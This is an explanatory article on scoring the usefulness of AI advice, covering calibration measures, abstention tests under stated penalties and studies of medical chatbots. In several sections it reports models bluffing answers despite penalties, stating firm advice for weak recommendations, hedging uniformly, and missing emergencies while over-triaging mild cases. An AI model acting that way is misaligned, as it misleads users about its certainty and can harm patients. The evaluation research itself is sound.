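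The same paper used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers that tested yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy, while fewer than 15% reported a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. Ranking models by accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by net benefit at a threshold of 50%, so accuracy counts a missed cancer and a needless biopsy as equally bad.

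Averaging net benefit across thresholds needs care because, as Millard and colleagues point out, net benefit counts a missed case as equally bad at every threshold and changes only the penalty for needless action. That may be wrong if people's thresholds differ because a miss would harm some more than others. Younger men, for example, may have a lower threshold for a prostate biopsy partly because they would lose more years of life if a cancer went undetected. The Brier score instead keeps the sum of the two penalties the same at every threshold, which may also be wrong. If the threshold varies among patients, it is safer to estimate how much harm each kind of mistake does to each group and add up the harm.

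### When nobody knows the reader's costs

A public chatbot may give the same estimate to a wealthy investor and to someone who can't afford to lose a month's wages. Its developer can't calculate a single net benefit that fits both. Two measures from theoretical computer science address this by accounting for many possible readers at once.

The first is decision calibration, which *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) defines for a chosen set of decision-makers who lose different amounts from the same errors. A model is decision-calibrated if, for every decision-maker in the set, the average loss calculated from the model's probabilities equals the average loss that actually occurs. This must hold whether they use the probabilities in the way that is best for them or in a way that is best for someone else in the set.

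Decision calibration guarantees that readers who treat the probabilities as true, and choose the best action given how bad each error would be for them, couldn't do better on average by adopting another reader's decision rule. It also lets them calculate their average loss in advance, which is useful when nobody follows up the outcomes.

Suppose a missed illness counts as a loss of 9 and a needless hospital visit as a loss of 1. For the 1,000 patients with a true risk of 12%, a model that estimates 8% breaks both guarantees. The patients stay at home and expect a total loss of 80 × 9 = 720, but the actual loss is 120 × 9 = 1,080, and going to hospital would have reduced it to 880. If a model estimates 22%, the patients correctly go to hospital, but they expect a loss of 780 and the actual loss is 880. That model therefore also fails the test of decision calibration, although its error changes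 no decision at this threshold.

Zhao and colleagues also show that ordinary tests of confidence protect only readers who are choosing between accepting the model's top answer and saying "I don't know", because the tests check only the probability of that answer. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 70% chance of indigestion, 29% of a strained muscle and 1% of a heart attack, but the true figures are 70%, 20% and 10%. The model's confidence in its top answer is perfectly calibrated, but a patient who would go to hospital if the risk of a heart attack were above 5% will wrongly stay at home.

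Checking the full set of probabilities for every possible reader can take an impractical amount of data, because the amount needed grows exponentially with the number of possible diagnoses. Zhao and colleagues reduce it with decision calibration, which considers only readers who choose among a limited number of actions. Their method of adjusting a model's probabilities for these readers led to better decisions than existing methods in tests on skin lesions and everyday photographs. The protection is weaker for readers with more choices. In *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025), the limit on how much a reader could lose through a small remaining error rises in proportion to the number of actions. Like net benefit, decision calibration concerns averages and does not guarantee a benefit to any individual patient.

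Calibration decision loss, which Hu and Wu introduced, covers every possible reader and any number of actions. For one reader, the tester calculates how much better the decisions would be if each estimate were replaced by the true frequency behind it. Calibration decision loss is the largest such improvement for any reader, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If it is 0.03, no reader who trusts the estimates loses more than 0.03 on average through miscalibration. Hu and Wu also show how it relates to expected calibration error:

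ECE² ≤ calibration decision loss ≤ 2 × ECE

With an ECE of 0.10, the worst-affected reader could therefore lose as little as 0.01 or as much as 0.20.

This measure suits a developer who knows nothing about the readers, but it can mislead about a particular reader. Hu and Wu's formula gives a loss between 0.04 and 0.08 for the estimate of 8%, and between 0.10 and 0.20 for the estimate of 22%, for the patients with a true risk of 12%. The estimate of 22% is worse because a reader with a threshold just below 22% would act when the risk was far too low to justify it. But a reader with a threshold of 10% should still prefer the estimate of 22%. Net benefit is the better guide when the consequences of each kind of error are known.

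### Can anyone measure these losses?

Test data can overstate calibration decision loss, as *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows with an example. A perfectly calibrated model gives estimates spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, and no two patients get the same number. Because each estimate appears only once in the test data, a tester who knows the outcomes could replace it with 1 if the event happened to that patient and 0 if it didn't, and so make perfect decisions. The calculated loss is therefore at least 1/9 however many patients the test includes, although the true loss is zero.

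Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) proved in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* that a tester can solve this problem by allowing only hindsight corrections that keep the estimates in the same order. The tester can then measure the loss from a reasonable amount of data. Requiring only that similar estimates get similar corrections isn't enough. The paper also proves that two common recalibration methods do nearly as well as the best correction of a similar kind, for a wide range of readers at once. Isotonic regression finds the best correction that keeps the order, while the other method sorts the estimates into equally large groups and replaces each estimate with its group's actual rate.

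A correction that must keep the order of the estimates can't fully repair a model that has the order wrong. If events that a model rates at 60% happen less often than those it rates at 40%, the correction can only merge the two groups. Bairaktari and colleagues therefore allow all corrections but round the estimates first, so that many patients share the same number. In their measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss, the coarseness of the rounding depends on how miscalibrated the model is. A reader who rounds the estimates in the same way can lose at most four times the measured value. Halving the sampling error takes roughly four times as many cases, compared with about eight for the best earlier measures that offer the same protection. In the paper's experiments, the new measure also varied least from sample to sample in most settings.

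Some measures avoid the sampling problem by ignoring tiny differences between estimates, but decisions can depend on those differences. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) describes a forecaster who predicts a 50.01% chance of rain on every day that stays dry and 49.99% on every day that it rains. These forecasts are almost identical to a constant 50%, which would be perfectly calibrated, so the smooth calibration error is only about 0.01%. Yet someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% would carry it only on the dry days. Hartline and colleagues limit the harm by adding random noise to the forecasts. This works on average, but few patients would want their treatment to depend on chance. When an estimate is this close to the decision threshold, conditional advice is more suitable.

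### Scoring advice by its strength

Worded advice is easier to measure than probabilities in one respect, because a model may use thousands of different probabilities but only a few levels of strength. A tester can group the advice by level and count how often, at each level, the recommended action was better for that person than the alternative.

Suppose a model's firm advice ("you should") is right in 75 of 100 cases and its conditional advice ("you could consider") is right in 70 of 100. The firm advice is more reliable, as it should be. But suppose a reader gains 1 point from following right advice and loses 9 from following wrong advice, perhaps because the advice is to put savings into a risky investment. Following all the firm advice would leave this reader with 75 − 25 × 9 = −150 points, compared with 0 for not acting on it.

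Hoessly's first comparison explains the result. A reader who loses 9 when firm advice is wrong and gains 1 when it is right has a decision threshold of 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, so the advice helps only if it is right more than 90% of the time. The model's firm advice is right 75% of the time. Calling it "75% reliable" would be accurate, but the words "you should" would still lead this reader to a worse decision.

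A reader who gains as much from right advice as they lose from wrong advice would net +50 by following the firm advice and +40 by following the conditional advice, so they should follow both. The difference in wording is useful only to readers with thresholds between 70% and 75%, because those with lower thresholds should act on both kinds of advice and those with higher thresholds should act on neither. A tester who reported only that firm advice was right more often would miss that the wording gives most people little help in deciding whether to act.

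Counting right and wrong answers also treats all errors at the same level as equally bad. If 24 of the 25 errors each waste an afternoon and the other is fatal, the tester should add up the losses. The Unsafe Confident Error Rate also counts confident errors without weighing their consequences. Errors in advice not to act need a separate count, because "you should stay at home" harms someone who needed to go.

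*A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) introduces the Fixed Risk Multicategorical (FIRM) score, which weather services can use to score warnings with ordered levels such as "none", "severe" and "extreme". The service chooses the boundaries between levels, how much each boundary matters, how bad a missed warning is compared with a false alarm, and whether near misses get a smaller penalty. *Evaluation and statistical correction of area-based heat index forecasts* (2024) applies the score to heatwave warnings and compares the results with those from never issuing a warning.

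A similar score could work for advice with four levels: no recommendation, "could consider", "should" and "must". Suppose the tester gives 9 penalty points for each level by which the advice is too weak and 1 for each level by which it is too firm. "You could consider going to hospital" gets 18 points when "you must go" was warranted, because it is two levels too weak. "You must go" gets 3 points when no recommendation was warranted, because it is three levels too firm.

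The FIRM score is consistent, which means forecasters get their best expected score by following the rule the service has set. A score that only rewards exact matches can encourage bad advice. Suppose an adviser thinks there is a 60% chance that an expert panel would make no recommendation and a 40% chance that it would write "must". Making no recommendation is more likely to match the panel exactly. But under the 9-to-1 penalties, the expected penalty is 0.4 × 27 = 10.8 points for making no recommendation and 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points for writing "must", so "must" is the better choice.

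A tester can't measure the warranted strength of advice the way a weather service can measure the actual temperature, so the tester has to get it from a guideline or a panel. If the guideline or panel is wrong, the score will be wrong too.

### Advice that always hedges

Calibration alone doesn't distinguish a well-informed model from one that avoids looking overconfident by giving everyone the same cautious answer, as Gopalan and Hu explain in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025). Suppose 1,000 people have chest pain and 50 of them are having a heart attack. A chatbot tells each of them, "There is about a 5% chance that this is a heart attack, so you could consider going to hospital." The 5% is right, so the expected calibration error is zero. Calibration decision loss is also zero, because no correction to a single number could help anyone tell the patients apart.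 The chatbot even has decision calibration for every possible reader. It provides too little information, but none of these measures can detect that because they count only the losses that come from misleading probabilities.

Another chatbot gives 100 of the same people a 40% risk and tells them to go at once. It gives the other 900 about a 1.1% risk and tells them to watch for changes. Of the 100, 40 are having a heart attack, as are 10 of the 900, so this chatbot is perfectly calibrated too. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 40 − 60/9, or about 33 net true positives per 1,000 people. The chatbot that gives everyone 5% has a net benefit of zero at that threshold, because a reader who trusts the figure stays at home. Their Brier scores also differ, at 0.034 for the chatbot that separates the patients and 0.048 for the other.

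The two chatbots are equally useful to someone with a threshold of 1%, who would go to hospital whichever one they asked. So if nearly everyone in a group should act, telling all of them to act may be the best policy, but a printed leaflet could do that as well as a chatbot.

Uniform hedging is harder to detect when the advice contains no numbers. "You could consider seeing a doctor" is rarely clearly false, so a test that penalises only overconfident errors will reward a model for writing it every time. A model that always stated 75% confidence would have an Unsafe Confident Error Rate of zero, because the cut-off is 80%. A tester should therefore also count how many people who needed firm advice got only conditional advice.

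No single score detects all these faults, so testers should report several together:

| What to report | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Net benefit at a stated threshold, compared with advising everyone and advising nobody | Whether following the model leads to better decisions than ignoring it |
| Average loss over a stated range of thresholds | Whether the result depends on one assumed threshold |
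| The number of cases, the share that were right and the total gain or loss at each level of strength | Whether firm advice is reliable enough to follow, and whether the wording separates good advice from bad |
| The gain available from recalibration | Whether correcting the estimates would be enough |
| The share of people needing firm advice who got only conditional advice | Whether the model avoids errors by hedging |

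When testers don't know how much each kind of error would harm a public chatbot's readers, calibration decision loss is a useful additional score, provided the model states probabilities and there are enough test cases. Expected calibration error can help explain a poor result, but testers shouldn't use it to judge which model is safer. They should also report every score separately for groups that the model may treat differently, such as men and women.

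Each figure also needs a margin of error. If firm advice is right in 75 of 100 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 66% to 82%. For conditional advice that is right in 70 of 100, the range is about 60% to 78%. A test of this size can't show that the model's firm advice is more reliable than its conditional advice. But a reader who needs advice to be right 90% of the time still has reason for caution, because both ranges end well below that.

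## Do models grow more cautious when mistakes cost more?

A developer could try to make a chatbot more careful by telling it how serious a wrong answer would be. Researchers test whether this works by adding a scoring rule to exam questions. A typical rule gives 1 point for a right answer, subtracts 9 for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining. If the penalty rises and the questions stay the same, a model that follows the rule should abstain more often.

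Suppose a model is 80% confident in an answer, a correct answer earns 1 point, and abstaining earns 0. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 points, answering has an expected score of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the model should abstain. If the penalty is 3, the expected score is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. The model should answer only when its confidence is above the decision threshold, which here is the penalty divided by the sum of the penalty and the reward. This threshold is 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

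*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that such a rule gives a model an incentive to abstain but doesn't ensure that its confidence matches its chance of being right. A model can score badly because its confidence is wrong or because its decisions don't reflect its confidence, and these faults need different remedies.

### Putting confidence targets in the instructions

Most tests of language models give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can never score worse than abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong. They argue that optimising models for such tests teaches them to bluff.

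Their remedy is to state a confidence target in each question. Under the instructions, the model should answer only if its confidence is above the target t, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. Some national exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties.

Kalai and colleagues want the penalty for wrong answers stated openly. If it is hidden, no single model can do best under both heavy and light penalties, because one that often abstains would score well under a heavy penalty and poorly under a light one. They concede that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but think this impractical because harm varies with the problem and the user. Even with an arbitrary penalty, as long as the model is told what it is, a tester can check whether the model adjusts by comparing accuracy and error rates at several penalty levels. This doesn't require asking the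 model for a probability.

### Exam questions and gambling

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, tested six models from 2024 on multiple-choice questions with four options. They used four combinations of reward and penalty:

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Threshold for answering |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −8 | 89% |
| +1 | −4 | 80% |
| +4 | −1 | 20% |
| +8 | −1 | 11% |

A random guess is right 25% of the time, so a model should answer everything in the last two settings.

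The models became only slightly more cautious. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 6% of questions in the most lenient of these settings and 22% in the harshest. GPT-4o's refusal rate rose from 3% to 6%. The researchers also tried an extreme rule under which a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could never help. The three models they checked still answered between 58% and 94% of the questions.

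The same three models did much better at pure gambling. When the researchers replaced the science question with four boxes, one of which held a prize, the models refused to open a box 93% to 99% of the time under the extreme rule. For a later version of *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, the researchers read 100 gambling responses and 100 responses to exam questions. The models calculated an expected score in 95 of the gambling responses but only 4 of the exam responses. In one of the other 96 exam responses, a model with 95% confidence argued that a penalty of 8 outweighed the possible gain, although answering had an expected score of 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55.

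The models could evidently do the arithmetic, so Wu and colleagues divided the task into three steps: answer the question, estimate confidence, and decide whether to submit the answer. They compared using one prompt for all three steps with using a separate prompt for each. The table gives average scores for the six models, where 1 is perfect and refusing every question scores 0. MedQA consists of questions from medical licensing exams.

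| Instructions | MedQA (+1, −8) | GPQA (+1, −8) | MedQA (+8, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scoring rule | −0.62 | −3.66 | 0.80 |
| Scoring rule | −0.57 | −3.47 | 0.79 |
| Scoring rule, three steps in one prompt | −0.60 | −3.43 | 0.80 |
| Scoring rule, three separate prompts | −0.16 | −1.31 | 0.76 |

Separate prompts helped far more than stating the penalty, which hardly helped. With them, GPT-4o's score on the medical questions rose from 0.16 to 0.48 at a penalty of 8. But the average model would still have done better by refusing every question. Separate prompts also made the models too cautious when the penalty was low, and GPT-4o-mini's medical score in the most lenient setting fell from 0.77 to 0.68. Two early reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also needed separate prompts to do well on GPQA.

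### Penalties of up to 100

In January 2026, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* introduced a harsher test called RiskEval. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points, depending on the penalty set. The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), and very hard questions from experts in many fields (Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE).

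Each prompt included the penalty but not the threshold, and the model gave its confidence along with its answer. The researchers then calculated policy consistency, which is how often the model's decision matched the one implied by its stated confidence. They also calculated normalized regret, which is the distance between the stated confidence and the threshold when the decision didn't match, and zero when it did. If a model answers with 80% confidence when the threshold is 90%, its normalized regret is 0.10.

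The models' stated confidence and abstention rates changed little as the penalty rose. The researchers report that the models almost never abstained, even at penalties of 10 or more, where the confidence threshold for answering is between 91% and 99%. On GPQA, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of about 68% at these penalties, yet its decisions matched its confidence only 0.5% of the time. It did somewhat better on HLE, where, judging by its figures, it declined up to about a fifth of the questions.

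The researchers also calculated how each model would have scored if software had withheld every answer whose stated confidence fell below the threshold. These are the results for five of the models on HLE at penalties of 10 or more. The scores are divided by the penalty plus 1, so a wrong answer subtracts nearly a full point and a right one adds less than a tenth of a point.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Calibration error (ECE) | Policy consistency | Normalized regret | Score | Score with outside rule |
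|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 48 points | 19% | 0.368 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 58 points | 26% | 0.159 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 76% | 47 points | 12% | 0.174 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 50 points | 40% | 0.084 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next (thinking) | 94% | 82 points | 49% | 0.025 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The rule improved the scores of all ten models, and GPT-5-nano gained the most. But even with the rule, all ten scored below 0, which is what a model would get by always abstaining. GPT-5-nano came closest to 0 because its stated confidence was so low that the rule withheld almost all of its answers.

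### Do models know their uncertainty but fail to use it?

The researchers conclude that models often estimate their uncertainty well but don't act on it. The HLE results are weak evidence that the estimates are good. Calibration errors for the ten models ranged from 47 to 85 points, so their stated confidence was far from their actual accuracy. The outside rule raised scores, but that doesn't show the confidence figures were informative, because at these penalties withholding more answers, even at random, would also have raised them.

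Regret can also mislead, because the researchers calculated it from each model's stated confidence rather than its real chance of being right. Qwen3-Next had the lowest regret of the ten models but one of the worse scores. Its stated confidence was usually near 100%, and given that confidence, answering was close to the right decision. At a penalty of 10, a model that answered every question wrongly with 99% stated confidence would have no regret.

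GPQA provides better evidence. At penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence was roughly right, with a calibration error of only 9 points. That confidence averaged 86%, which is below the threshold for answering, but the model still answered most of the questions. Its decisions matched its confidence in 16% of cases. Acting on its confidence would have raised its score from −0.181 to 0.007.

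The prompt's wording may be part of the reason, since it asked each model to "provide your best answer" and mentioned abstaining only in the scoring rule. But when the researchers added an instruction to abstain if not confident enough, the models' behaviour hardly changed, so the wording can't easily explain the whole result. The researchers also acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may differ from its internal confidence, and that its decisions could fit the internal confidence better.

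In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's confidence predicts when it will decline to answer. They first asked four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, to answer 1,000 factual questions with no option to abstain, and estimated confidence from the probabilities of the answer options. They then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second far better than the question's topic or the availability of relevant information did.

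They also changed Gemma's activations directly. They used examples where the model was more or less confident to calculate a pattern of activations associated with high confidence. Adding this pattern made Gemma abstain less, and subtracting it made Gemma abstain more. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the researchers had defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the pattern may have acted partly on the tendency to abstain itself.

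These findings are compatible with RiskEval's. A model can use its confidence to choose which questions to skip and still set the wrong cut-off for the penalty. When Kumaran and colleagues told the models what threshold to use, the models abstained more often at higher thresholds, but the prompt also told them to choose an answer, rate their confidence and compare it with the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that GPT-4o still abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%, although a random guess among four options would be right 25% of the time.

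### Later models and clearer instructions

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues reported the most encouraging replication in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (April 2026). They put 4,326 short factual questions to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and stated both the threshold and the credit for abstaining. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose. At a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

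However, the models adjusted too little. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. These models may have responded more than those in RiskEval because they were more capable or because their instructions gave the threshold directly, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell.

Moon's November 2026 study separates the effect of the instructions from that of the threshold. It applied the same scoring rule to 12 versions of four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than 1 percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold.

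The models were already abstaining on 93% of questions at a threshold of 50%, so a tester who saw only the 91% could easily have concluded, wrongly, that they were responding to the threshold. The high starting rate left little room for an increase, but several other models that abstained on only about 40% to 65% of questions also hardly responded.

Moon then showed each model its earlier answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct and asked whether to submit it, so the model didn't have to estimate its own confidence. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. They averaged 0.18 when the prompt left out the question and answer, a difference similar to the one Wu and colleagues found between exams and gambling. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 when given the probability, but their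 decisions about unassisted answers still barely changed with the threshold. Better confidence estimates alone would not have made these models follow the threshold closely.

Moon's results come from small models and may not apply to the leading ones. The leading models have also changed since Kalai and colleagues ran their tests.

### Applying the rule outside the model

If a model doesn't apply a confidence threshold reliably, software can apply it instead. The model gives an answer and a confidence estimate, and the software withholds the answer if the estimate is below the threshold. Raising the threshold then never increases the number of questions the system answers, but inaccurate estimates can still lead to poor decisions. On the school mathematics problems in RiskEval, this rule slightly lowered GPT-5-nano's average score, from 0.434 to 0.425, because the model was underconfident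 and the software withheld correct answers.

Moon tried to correct the estimates first. The model judged whether its own answer was true, and isotonic regression recalibrated the probability it gave to "true". With a threshold of 50%, the system answered 46% of the questions and scored clearly higher than the approach of instructing the model to reply "I abstain". At 75%, the scores were too close to tell which approach was better, and using the uncorrected probabilities scored worse than always abstaining.

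The correction also depended on the questions used to make it. When Moon calibrated the system on one set of trivia questions and tested it on another, the system answered too many questions at a threshold of 75% and again did worse than always abstaining. A developer who calibrated a medical chatbot on exam questions could have the same problem with real patients, who describe their symptoms less completely.

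Kalai and colleagues tested a simpler safeguard in their 2026 paper. The model answers twice, compares the answers and abstains if they disagree. At a penalty of 1, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30, and it helped the other three models too. The method can't catch a mistake that the model makes both times. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training can improve models' confidence estimates.

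### From exam questions to advice

These tests are most relevant to tools that either answer a factual question or pass it to a person. A hospital could reasonably use them to decide whether to let a model choose which questions to refer to a doctor. The results so far suggest that the hospital shouldn't rely only on telling the model the penalty for a mistake.

Evaluations with stated penalties reveal less about wording, because an adviser can hedge, ask for more information or recommend a test as well as answer or abstain. Kalai and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that grading answers as right, wrong or "I don't know" leaves out such responses and treats all errors as equally serious. In 2026 they added that real users rarely state a threshold. A patient asking about chest pain won't say how serious a mistake would be, so the model has to infer this from the symptoms. A model that ignores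 stated penalties might still have learned from medical texts to treat chest pain as urgent.

Abstaining also isn't always safe. In these exams it scores 0 whatever the penalty for a wrong answer, but someone having a heart attack could die if a chatbot declined to advise them.

A more relevant test would change only the consequences, not the probabilities, and grade the wording of the recommendation. Suppose a drug has a 60% chance of relieving back pain. If its worst side effect changes from mild nausea to a small risk of internal bleeding, the recommendation to take it should become weaker. Suppose a rash has a 5% chance of being an infection. If that infection changes from one that clears up without treatment to one that can kill within a day, the recommendation to see a doctor should become much stronger. A model that hedged more whenever the stakes rose would handle the drug case correctly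 but would wrongly weaken its advice to see a doctor about the rash.

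## What have tests of medical advice found?

Most medical tests of language models only mark answers as right or wrong. The most direct test so far of certainty inflation in medicine is by Maida and colleagues, who compared how firmly a model worded its advice with the strength that guideline panels had given to the same advice.

### Firm wording for weak recommendations

The researchers wrote a short case for each of 59 recommendations from four European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy guidelines, which cover the removal of bowel polyps, follow-up after polyps or cancer, and inherited cancer risk. In December 2025 they gave the cases to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced, and asked it for the most appropriate management according to current guidelines.

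Three specialists marked each answer pass or fail on content and on wording. An answer passed on content if it recommended what the guideline recommends, and on wording if its language suited both the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence. For example, an answer that used "should" or "must" for a weak recommendation failed on wording.

| Guideline recommendations | Content matched | Wording matched |
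|---|---|---|
| All 59 | 91.5% | 74.6% |
| 44 strong | 90.9% | 86.4% |
| 15 weak | 93.3% | 33.3% |
| 41 with high- or moderate-quality evidence | 92.7% | 90.2% |
| 18 with low-quality evidence | 88.9% | 44.4% |

GPT-5.2 reproduced the content of weak and strong recommendations equally accurately, but it usually worded the weak ones too firmly. This could affect many patients, because physicians and medical students surveyed by Griebenow and colleagues were much more willing to treat every eligible patient when the recommendation was strong than when it was weak. If doctors respond to a chatbot's "should" as they do to a panel's strong recommendation, they may treat patients who would have declined after a proper discussion.

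GPT-5.2 worded 33% of the weak recommendations suitably, but because there were only 15 of them, the true share could plausibly be between 15% and 58%. For strong recommendations the range is 73% to 94%, so the gap between the two is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain. The researchers also collected only one answer to each question, and a second answer might have used a different verb. Their counts contain small errors. They report 44 suitably worded answers in total, but their figures for strong and weak recommendations add up to 43, and those for the two levels of evidence add up to 45. If the missing answer belongs with the weak recommendations, their share rises to 40%, which still leaves a large gap.

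A bigger concern is that the specialists knew the grade of each recommendation when they scored the wording, and one of them had helped write the cases. They agreed almost perfectly, but people who all know that a recommendation is weak may all be quick to judge "should" too strong. Scoring the wording without seeing the grades would have avoided this.

The yes-or-no mark for wording also combines how firmly an answer recommends an action with whether it conveys the quality of the evidence. Ten of the 44 strong recommendations had low-quality evidence. A good answer to one of these would recommend the action firmly and state that the evidence is weak, but the mark can't show which part an answer got wrong.

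The researchers then asked all 59 questions again, adding an instruction to consider the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence and to word the answer accordingly. The number of suitably worded answers rose from 44 to 56 (94.9%), and the number with matching content rose from 54 to 57. GPT-5.2 can't have done this by hedging every answer, because 44 of the recommendations were strong and only three answers failed on wording. It was evidently able to word more answers suitably than it did by default. The improvement may be somewhat overstated, because raters who know the grade will find it easy to pass an answer that mentions a "weak recommendation". Few patients would think to add such an instruction.

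### How soon to get help

Patients also ask chatbots how soon they need to see a doctor, a question of triage. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 30 scenarios, each with one version that gave only symptoms and another that added test results or examination findings. Each of the 60 versions had 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and sex, added obstacles such as a lack of insurance, or added a friend's opinion of the symptoms. ChatGPT Health gave the resulting 960 answers in January 2026, when it ran on a small version of GPT-5.

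Three physicians decided how urgent each case was. For half of the 60 versions they accepted only one level of urgency:

| Right advice | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% |

The tool did worst on the most and least urgent cases. It advised 33 of the 64 emergency patients (52%) to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also advised 83 of the 128 patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, though it sent none of them to an emergency department.

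Of the 33 missed emergencies, 28 were variants of one asthma attack and the other five were the ketoacidosis case with laboratory results. One asthma answer called a raised carbon dioxide level "an early sign you're not ventilating well" but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as a reason to wait.

Some of the over-cautious advice was more reasonable than the score suggests, because the tool was more cautious when test results were missing. One patient had a sore throat and a slight fever. The tool advised staying at home in all 16 variants that included a negative test for strep, a bacterial infection. It advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 13 of the 16 variants without the test. The physicians had marked staying at home as correct for both, but a patient without a test result faces more uncertainty, and getting tested can be sensible. Across all the cases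 suited to home care, the tool's advice was too urgent in 95% of answers without test results and 34% of answers with them.

For the other half of the cases, the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency, and 96% of the tool's answers matched one of them. When the choice was between going to the emergency department and seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, the tool chose the less urgent option 73% of the time, although missing an emergency is usually the worse mistake.

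A friend's reassurance or alarm, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", also affected the tool's advice in these borderline cases. The advice shifted in 13% of answers with such a comment and 3% without one. About half of all shifts were towards less urgent care, and nearly all shifts after a comment stayed within the acceptable range.

The tool's warnings about suicide were less predictable. In one case, a 27-year-old man had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 answers when the prompt described only his symptoms, but in none of another 16 when it also included normal blood results, which are no evidence that a suicidal person is safe.

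Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026) includes OpenAI's reply. A spokesperson argued that the study didn't reflect typical use, because the company had designed the tool for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The spokesperson also said that only a limited number of users had access and that OpenAI was still improving the tool. The point about follow-up questions is fair for cases that gave only symptoms, since the prompt told the tool to choose a level even if it would normally ask for more information. It is weaker for the ketoacidosis case, where the laboratory results already showed an emergency.

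### Changing the format of the answer

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the same 60 cases without the 16 variants. It used the original prompts and a version rewritten in a patient's own words, which a physician checked for changes in meaning. The models either chose one of the four levels by letter or answered freely. Two language models then assigned each free answer to a level.

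| Case description | Form of answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 82% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 81% | 35% |
| Patient's words | Letter | 84% | 21% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 79% | 50% |

The format hardly changed overall accuracy, but it changed the share of missed emergencies by a factor of three. The figures for missed emergencies cover only the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, with two versions of each. When these cases were phrased in a patient's words, every free-text answer that counted as a miss had been placed at the 24-to-48-hour level. A typical answer to the ketoacidosis case without laboratory results told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. This advice was firm but conditional, and the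 scale had no level for it.

By a keyword count, 60% of the free-text answers to the rewritten cases made their advice to seek more urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report, and 37% asked the patient a question. A test that converts each answer to a single urgency level discards this information. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest giving the model scripted replies to its questions before scoring its final advice.

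Their comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from scoring, because the models wrote new answers for each format and may have given different advice. The first version of their paper concluded that natural conversation improves triage. They withdrew that general claim after the larger test, in which free answers to the rewritten cases were slightly less accurate than letter choices on the original prompts. Changing the answer format can also shift results in opposite directions. In an asthma case from their earlier experiment, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it answered freely.

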